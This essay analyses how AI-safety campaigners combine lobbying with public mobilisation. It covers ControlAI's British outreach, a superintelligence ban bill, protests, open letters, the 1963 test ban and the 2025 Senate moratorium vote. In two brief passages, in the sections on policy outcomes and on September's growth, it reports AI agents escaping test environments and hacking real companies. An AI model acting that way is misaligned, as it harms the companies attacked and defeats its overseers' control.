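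The argument that a superintelligence would kill people everywhere, no matter who built it, suits a campaign for an international agreement unusually well. If one built in California would kill people in Shanghai as surely as one built in China would, winning the race to build it protects nobody. A reader who accepts this premise has a reason to want a treaty and not just a national law.

The institute's draft treaty gives that reader something to ask for. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections, while the five that already had them promised to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country has joined that treaty, so campaigners can cite it as a counterexample when told that rivals will never accept limits on a powerful technology. Most supporters will never read the draft,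 and its details matter less to them than knowing that specialists have written one.

A ban on superintelligence would be harder to secure than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was. That treaty mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons and let the leading powers keep theirs. A ban would have to stop the leaders, the United States and China, before anyone had built superintelligence, and they would be giving up more than anyone else.

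### Extinction, or jobs and children

Supporters of public pressure disagree most about what to say to people. PauseAI and the institute lead with the risk of catastrophe. PauseAI refuses to associate itself with general hostility to AI, because it fears violence on the fringes and expects a movement built on other grievances to drift. McCoy wants a coalition around the harms people already feel, such as lost jobs, surveillance, danger to children and data centres in their towns. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he told Transformer, referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He blames all these harms on a small group of billionaires who answer to nobody, and thinks the people who suffer them will fight hardest.

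John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, has reached a similar view and talks of taking "side roads" to his goal, meaning other public concerns about AI. Data centres are one such concern, and Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed having them near their communities.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Forced choices avoid a common problem with ratings, in which people score everything highly. Messages about jobs scored highest, while messages about children came close and had the most consistent scores. Extinction scored lowest of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to engage with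 dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nuclear war looks like an exception, and suggest that people could picture it because of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War.

People can find a message compelling without acting on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility. Similarly, messages about AI's economic effects made people less willing to act in the cross-country experiment. Social Change Lab measured willingness to act in a trial with 3,467 British adults, reported in March 2026. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Jobs therefore ranked quite differently in Britain and the United States, while extinction came last in both.

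People who work on AI's present harms worry that talk of extinction will distract the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that the groups differed in content but not in tone.

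The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment.

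These experiments should reassure people who campaign on bias or deepfakes, at least about public opinion. But they measured reactions immediately after people read a few headlines, and participants did not have to divide limited attention between issues. Legislators do, and they could use the year's only AI bill to address a single problem.

Leicht fears the opposite, that jobs and data centres will push extinction out. The published results don't settle that. McCoy's answer is more about politics than psychology. He says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. Extinction is already last on the public's list, so an advocate who stays out of the coalition has little to protect. That is a good reason to join, but, like Leicht's plan for narrow interest groups, it doesn't explain how a campaign over a data centre in Ohio would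 lead to an agreement with China. Someone in the coalition would still have to persuade the others that their problem crosses borders, and the extinction campaigners are the ones with an argument for that.

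## The case for combining the two

Some campaigners favour combining elite persuasion with mass mobilisation. A minister needs both an AI policy she can sign, which a briefing can provide, and a reason to fight the industry over it, which a march can provide. In the invented negotiation between two countries, the widest range of deals appeared only when advisers had convinced the president and voters had also changed their minds. These campaigners disagree about who should do each job and in what order.

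### Ways to divide the work

One organisation can both lobby legislators and mobilise the public. It knows which legislators are hesitating and can ask their constituents to write to them, and it asks for the same thing in public as in private. But its public campaigning also affects its reputation with legislators, so they may refuse to meet it if it exaggerates in a video.

Alternatively, separate organisations can each do one job and keep their distance. A protest group can then demand a complete halt while a policy group discusses incident reporting. The policy group may even gain from the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing raises or lowers support for its moderates. Leicht's plan for narrow interest groups divides the labour further. Few groups do only one of these jobs, though. PauseAI UK organises protests, but it also wrote an open letter that 63 British politicians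 signed, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

Campaigners can also work in sequence, persuading officials first and then mobilising the public to get the agreement ratified. Leicht objects that a movement can't revise its demands, but here it doesn't need to, because the public is asked only to support a finished text. The drawback is that the campaign can't make progress until a leader is willing to negotiate.

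### How ControlAI works

ControlAI is the clearest current example of one organisation doing both. Its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to draft specific laws against superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions, and ask each of them to take a public position. Staff write to legislators, most of whom have never heard of ControlAI, and offer a briefing. They then ask the legislators to sign a statement and, later, to speak in a debate or support an amendment.

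*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest assessment. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and had about three people briefing British politicians. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed in support of its campaign, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce roughly 80 signatures, so dozens of politicians probably signed without a briefing.

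More recent totals are less precise. ControlAI says on its page about British work that it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. As of August 2026, its *Superintelligent AI* listed more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada, and reported that ControlAI had briefed over 400 lawmakers across those two countries, the United States and Germany.

ControlAI also runs local chapters and an online tool for writing to representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to only five to ten signatures. ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages. Both could be true if the emails made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, but nobody has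 measured that.

ControlAI pays video creators because few people watch its own videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on the group's YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The creators it pays do not necessarily agree with it. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill us.

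To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, so ControlAI has recruited at about twice the rate. The Big Ask, another campaign in the comparison, is better evidence for combining the two approaches than ControlAI is. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 to push for a climate law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, while a parliamentary team of between 10 and 20 worked inside Westminster. The campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing a motion is a small commitment for an MP, however, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

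Greenpeace's 2023 campaign in Britain collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but these produced only 10,315 emails to parliamentary candidates. ControlAI asks politicians for support directly, so it doesn't depend on turning pledges into pressure.

### What has happened to policy

The statement's 125 signatories make a mild request. They call superintelligence a threat to national and global security and ask Britain for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they mention neither a ban nor an international agreement. People who support the statement can want quite different things. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, said in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that success for her would include serious investment in British AI as well as formal recognition of the threat.

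ControlAI has also turned some supporters into sponsors of legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter, proposed a version in the Lords in September. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea.

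On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill would also restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could be used to build such a system, and push for international agreement on a ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also asked him to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

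At the end of November Burnham moved towards the letter's other request. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The compact would not ban superintelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Trump's.

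ControlAI's supporters had asked for something similar eleven weeks earlier, and their campaign may have made the idea familiar in Parliament. But other causes would probably have been enough to get the prime minister's attention. Downing Street cited warnings from the government's own AI Security Institute and Burnham's conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI agents had also broken out of their test environments and attacked real companies that summer.

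ControlAI also has much less contact with ministers than AI companies do. lgonza found at least 530 recorded meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The two or three officials who Segerie says matter are mostly not among those signing ControlAI's statement.

### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, came out of both elite persuasion and mass mobilisation. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons above ground, which spread radioactive fallout. Scientists such as the chemist Linus Pauling campaigned against the tests. In 1957 Norman Cousins, the editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. It began with a newspaper advertisement, signed by 48 prominent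 Americans, that called for all countries to stop testing immediately.

Officials noticed the protests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned President Eisenhower that the political losses from testing would outweigh the "slight military gains," according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023). The three powers stopped testing in 1958 and began to negotiate. They failed to agree on a treaty and resumed testing in 1961.

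The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the talks new urgency. *Looking Back*, an article by Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, describes what Cousins did next. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to speak to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations with the Vatican. Before leaving, Cousins asked President John F. Kennedy whether he wanted to send a message too, and Kennedy asked him to say that Washington wanted a test ban. Cousins talked with Khrushchev for more than three hours in December. Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter devoted entirely to a test ban.

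The talks then stalled over inspections. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three a year because he believed Kennedy would settle for that, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. After six hours with Cousins, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding, but said Kennedy had to make the next move. Cousins suggested a speech offering the Russians a new relationship, and Kennedy's speechwriter worked from a draft by Cousins. On 10 June Kennedy gave the speech at American University, announced that he had halted atmospheric tests, and said talks would open in Moscow.

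Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 12 days. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

Kennedy then needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. He formed a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins ran, and told its organisers on 7 August that they had taken on a very tough job, according to Common Dreams (2013). Cousins debated the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent, on television. Private bargaining also continued, and when the Senate debate opened in September, Kennedy agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 14 votes to spare. Council for a Livable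 World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009) reports that most Republican senators voted for it, including their leader, Everett Dirksen.

| Stage | Private work | Public pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Getting on the agenda | Cousins helped persuade Adlai Stevenson to make testing an issue in his 1956 presidential campaign | SANE and similar groups abroad raised the political cost of testing |
| Opening talks | Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and proposed the June speech | Protest helped bring about the 1958 talks but could not settle the 1963 dispute |
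| Shaping the text | Negotiators dropped underground tests to avoid inspections | Fallout was a major public complaint, and a ban on atmospheric tests dealt with it |
| Winning ratification | Kennedy reassured senators about weapons development | The Citizens Committee campaigned for approval |
| Keeping it in force | Weapons scientists could keep testing underground, so they had less reason to want to withdraw | Breaking the treaty would have brought back fallout |

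The last row is inference. The treaty did survive Kennedy's assassination that November and Khrushchev's fall a year later.

Protesters had been at work for six years before Kennedy asked anyone to campaign for ratification, so this history is not a model for persuading leaders first and the public afterwards. Public campaigning came both before and after the private persuasion. It is unclear how much the last public campaign mattered. The JFK Library says that Kennedy had to convince a fearful public and a divided Senate, while Wittner credits the committee, the administration's lobbying and existing feeling against nuclear weapons. The result also fell short of SANE's goal of ending all testing, since tests continued underground. The United States signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

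### What can go wrong

Coordination can make real support look manufactured. ControlAI drafts a bill, briefs the MPs who might support it, helps their constituents write to them and pays for videos on the subject. Each step is open and ordinary, but an official who sees that one organisation is behind all of them may discount them, as Leicht warned. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, already blames what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

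The test ban campaign was more openly coordinated than this, since the president had set up the committee that lobbied the Senate. This probably did the campaign little harm because peace groups had existed for years before he needed them. Open coordination would be riskier for a movement that first appeared in the month a treaty needed votes.

Insiders can also lose a government's trust because of what their allies or colleagues say in public. The case of Cousins suggests that this isn't inevitable, since Kennedy relied on him even though he led a public campaign against nuclear testing while Kennedy's government was testing. But Kennedy wanted a test ban too, and Cousins was a famous editor with unusual access. An adviser to a government that opposes any agreement has less protection. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that money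 on both sides has polarised the field, and that policymakers now see AI safety as something to support or, in the Trump administration's case, to resist. ControlAI's signing rate suggests that its publicity does not put off many backbenchers. Its lack of ministerial meetings might be due to that publicity or to its focus on Parliament.

A small organisation that tries both elite persuasion and mass mobilisation may also lack the money to do either well. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and early in 2026 it had funding only until the middle of the year. The Future of Life Institute's application form for video creators mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. One ControlAI employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, so a campaign that buys a video instead of hiring another adviser may be giving up dozens of meetings.

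### What would show that combining works better

The signatures don't show whether combining the two methods works better than briefings alone, because nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if ControlAI had spent it all on briefings. A fair test would randomly divide 400 MPs whom the campaign had not yet contacted into four groups of 100. One group would get briefings, another emails from constituents, a third both, and the last neither.

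Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 MPs act in a group that gets only a briefing, 5 in a group that gets only emails, and none in a group that gets neither. If 25 act in a group that gets both, the effects add up, and the campaign should spend its next pound on whichever approach is cheaper per MP who acts. If 40 act, each approach makes the other more effective, as supporters of combining them claim. If only 15 act, the emails have made the briefings less effective. "Acting" should mean something politically risky, such as voting against one's own party, because signing a statement takes little commitment. MPs talk to one another, so the groups would not stay fully separate, but even a rough result would be better evidence than any campaign has now.

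That experiment would not show whether one organisation should do both jobs or two should split them. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar organisations with similar budgets. As a first step, Torchbearer's members plan to study other groups that use ControlAI's method, to see whether it works without ControlAI's own staff.

Researchers can't run experiments on treaties, so the evidence for combining the two approaches has to come from history, and one successful campaign is not enough. They would need cases in which campaigners used both approaches and failed, and cases in which one approach succeeded alone. Knopf's *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy* found that citizens' movements affected American policy in every case he studied, but through different mechanisms each time, so the best combination may vary too. The comprehensive test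 ban would be a good first case, since a president signed it and the Senate still rejected it.

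## What expert statements and protests on AI have achieved since 2023

No AI campaign has yet produced a treaty. But the campaigns since 2023 had definite demands, and the public record shows roughly how many people took part and what governments and companies did next. Working out what would have happened without the campaigns is much harder.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the first prominent statement by AI scientists, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Ministers and journalists would have wanted to talk about AI that spring even if no scientist had signed anything. Some governments were already writing rules, including the European Commission, which had proposed its AI Act in 2021. China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, two weeks after the first open letter and much too soon for the letter to have caused them.

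### The 2023 statements and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk (Morgan 2026), and the number of signatories later passed 30,000. No company paused, and Musk announced his own new AI company that July.

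In April twelve members of the European Parliament, all working on the AI Act, responded to the letter in writing. They said they shared some of its concerns, though they found parts of it alarmist, and asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit on AI. This is better evidence of influence than most, because the politicians themselves referred to the letter. But neither leader convened a summit. Britain did, and there is no sign that its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took the idea from the members of parliament.

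On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second statement, the 22-word sentence on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. It had about 350 signatories at first and made no specific demand that a government could refuse. Sunak said his government was looking at it very carefully, and eight days after its publication he announced that Britain would host a summit.

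Sunak's private meeting with the heads of the same three companies on 24 May explains the summit at least as well as the public statement does. Downing Street's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats", so he had heard the argument six days before the statement appeared. He also wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after it left the European Union, and he announced the summit as he set off to see Biden in Washington. The statement may have made the summit easier to explain to newspapers.

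At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the EU signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to keep talking but accepted no limits. The summit put AI safety on governments' agenda, the first of the five stages, and created a forum, but nobody there had a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

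Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched alongside the Bletchley summit, has probably mattered more than the summit's declaration. Transformer credits it with recruiting technical staff from leading companies and prompting other countries to set up similar bodies. Now called the AI Security Institute, it issued some of the warnings that Downing Street cited for Burnham's Manchester Compact. A Conservative government's decision in 2023, which followed mostly private persuasion, helped inform a Labour government's decision three years later.

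Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their safety tests to the government. Advocates had worked for rules like this, but the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and had secured voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023. Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, which gave him more to worry about. With so many influences on Biden, the scientists' statements can't be assigned a specific share of the credit. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

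### The call for red lines at the United Nations

The Global Call for AI Red Lines made the most precise international demand of any expert statement. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Segerie's organisation, CeSIA, helped organise the call.

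Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump had not softened this position when he spoke in Shenzhen in November 2026, although Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he acknowledged some bad elements in the technology that needed careful handling.

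In August 2025, a month before Ressa spoke, the UN General Assembly had already agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, so neither resulted from the call. The agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should always be involved in military decisions is closer to a red line, and it came before the deadline. But officials on both sides already had wording to extend, because Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the new agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, and he described no means of enforcing it.

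The organisers can reasonably claim smaller achievements. Segerie's team used the idea of red lines to get a section on dangerous AI behaviour into a UNESCO draft. Burnham has proposed four guardrails that resemble red lines, and he plans to pursue them at the G20 in 2027, after the call's deadline.

### Protests at company offices

PauseAI's British branch began with two people. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was the only person to join a fellow campaigner's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through PauseAI, wanted civil disobedience, so they started Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024.

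Stop AI demands a permanent and binding international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and chained them shut. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on to a stage in San Francisco and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to appear at their trial. The group made national headlines. OpenAI could not have granted its main demand, because only governments can make a binding international ban.

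The hunger strikes of September 2025 also targeted companies. Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, sat outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, and called on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that pressure on a company comes from "coming every day" and "actually being annoying", not from one-day protests. Morgan lists coverage in *Business Insider*, *Futurism* and *The Verge*, but neither company responded.

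Trazzi later claimed success with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. His group, Stop The AI Race, had asked Hassabis to say publicly that he would pause if other companies did. Stop The AI Race (2026) reports that Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in Davos the following January that he was open to a conditional pause. If so, he said more or less what Trazzi had asked for. But Hassabis had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, and he might have given any interviewer the same answer. The remark also committed him to very little, since he knew that his competitors had not agreed to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause if its models became too dangerous, which hurt the campaign more than Hassabis's remark had helped it.

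### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second major appeal. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. The 2023 statements had relied on scientists and executives. Both groups signed this one too, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but newspapers focused on Prince Harry, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. Anyone could sign, and more than 100,000 people eventually did.

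The institute moved from expert persuasion towards public pressure by asking the public to sign, though signing online takes little effort. No government adopted the prohibition. The bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026 has the same aim, but ControlAI wrote it and was already working for a ban before the statement appeared. The statement's most solid achievement was to put Bannon and Rice, who agree on almost nothing else, on the same list. This may reassure legislators who fear that the cause belongs to the other party.

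The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that Americans had just invented it. A campaigner who asks him to ban superintelligence is, in his vocabulary, asking him to ban an existing technology that he is proud of.

### Turnout at the marches

Protest attendance had grown from 60 to 300 by February 2026, which organisers saw as a breakthrough. PauseAI had joined with Pull the Plug, a new British group whose founders include Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates peak attendance at 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Pull the Plug counted 500 across the day, including a discussion afterwards. Many marchers cared more about data centres, water or artists' work than about extinction.

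Numbers for San Francisco are just as uncertain. The online invitation to Stop The AI Race's march on 21 March lists 189 people as having gone, but that figure may count registrations. Campbell's local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026), describes "dozens" at the start. Smaller gatherings followed in the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside the technology conference in September, and a national walkout in October drew a similar number to OpenAI's office. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) says that the walkout covered 50 cities and college campuses. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched in August. In November about 150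 people marched in San Francisco, while Yeni Şafak reports hundreds in London.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Stop developing the next generation of AI |
| Mid-2025 | London | A few dozen | Google should keep its safety promises |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 | Slow down, with many other grievances |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | About 200 | Company heads should promise to pause if all the others do |
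| September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Stop the AI race |
| October 2026 | San Francisco, with rallies across 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen | A freeze, and regulation by Congress |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, with rallies in some 20 cities | About 150 | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence |
| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation |

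These protests are tiny by the standards of other causes. London police estimated that 750,000 people marched against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, about 2,500 times as many as marched on AI in February 2026. Britain still joined the invasion a month later, so a large turnout does not guarantee success. The AI movement also appears to have grown slowly compared with other new movements, which is a fairer comparison. Extinction Rebellion drew roughly 1,500 people to its launch in Parliament Square in October 2018, and police arrested more than 1,000 of its supporters in April 2019. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone in August 2018, and millions of people joined climate strikes 13 months later.

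PauseAI's growth from two people to 300 in three years was exponential, as Miller says, but the months since February look different. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026, yet the London march two months later drew only hundreds. If 20,000 people had joined and 500 marched, fewer than one new supporter in 40 would have turned up, since some of the marchers were surely existing supporters. The November march in San Francisco was smaller than the one in March, though by then Stop The AI Race was running rallies in about twenty cities, including one of about 100 people in Paris.

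Trazzi's group also changed its demand, from a promise by three chief executives in March to a treaty between two presidents by November. Leicht expects members to feel betrayed when a movement changes its demand, but this one did so without a public split. It was an easy test of that prediction, because the group was small and the new demand was more ambitious than the old one. A movement that had to settle for less would find the change harder.

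The sudden growth in September is some of the clearest evidence about what attracts attention, and it does not favour marching. Miller told Foot that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He attributed the change to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, saying that AI researchers seriously believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. News had also spread of AI agents hacking companies. Three years of protests had not had anything like this effect, though they did mean that PauseAI existed when people went looking for something to join. Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, responded that week that the government should heed the warnings of people "at the forefront" of developing AI, meaning insiders like Coxon.

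### The 99–1 vote in the US Senate

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill. This is the clearest policy victory in the record, but it was entirely domestic. The vote was about whether American states could enforce their own AI laws, and it did not limit what companies could build or place any obligation on other countries.

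Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium in 2024. Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year version into the budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote in May 2025. Few people had noticed the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, admitted on 3 June that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted against the bill if she had.

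A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its contents have to concern spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator in charge of the provision, therefore wrote it so that states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in grants. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states could lose their share of a much larger fund, $42 billion for broadband internet, which gave governors with no opinion about AI a reason to write to a senator.

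Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that 17 governors and 37 state attorneys general sent letters to Republican leaders in the Senate. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* also lists more than 140 civil society groups and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank. Unions, churches and children's charities also joined in.

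This opposition had weakened the moratorium but not defeated it. On the last weekend in June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, its loudest Republican critic, agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some child safety laws. Advocacy groups said that her state, Tennessee, would still lose its protections for children and artists because of a loophole. On Monday morning, the moratorium seemed to have enough votes to pass.

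Nguyen reconstructed the next 20 hours from interviews. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump's circle, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his programme, *War Room*. The two men and their guests spent the day urging viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for large companies. Davis says 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also phoned Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she abandoned the deal. She publicly abandoned it at 8 p.m., and an hour later filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor.

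AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* says that Davis, meanwhile, texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lobbyists for the moratorium expected a supportive statement from Trump at 1 a.m. It never came, and by about 4 a.m. the remaining Republicans had given up.

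The campaign changed a few decisive votes, and the 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate its influence. All 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium, as did the Republicans Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and, by that evening, Blackburn. That made 50 votes, one short of a majority, and Susan Collins added the 51st. The other 48 senators who voted for removal, including Cruz, did so when the moratorium was already lost and Trump had given them no reason to defend it.

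Supporters of mass mobilisation and of elite persuasion can both claim the Senate's 99-1 vote to remove the AI moratorium. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credits a "massive coalition" whose members called their senators. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* calls it a victory for consumer advocates, civil rights groups and parents. A supporter of quiet persuasion can answer that governors, attorneys general and Heritage are elites, and that the last obstacles were removed after phone calls to one senator and text messages to the president. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek, the chief lobbyist of the Future of Life Institute, said the same, although the institute had reason to want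 the credit itself.

Bannon and Davis have reason to exaggerate their influence, and the lobbyists they defeated had reason to blame an unusual ambush. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. Thierer thinks the deciding factor was Republican hostility to large technology companies, which was already years old. The phone campaign was modest. Even if all 9,000 contacts had gone to Republican senators, each office would have received about 170. But the callers were the kind of voters who decide Republican primaries, and the men who had urged them to call could also reach Blackburn and Trump the same day. Either the calls or that access alone would probably have achieved less. The vote is therefore a good example of combining elite persuasion and mass mobilisation, though the people who combined them were mostly not AI safety campaigners.

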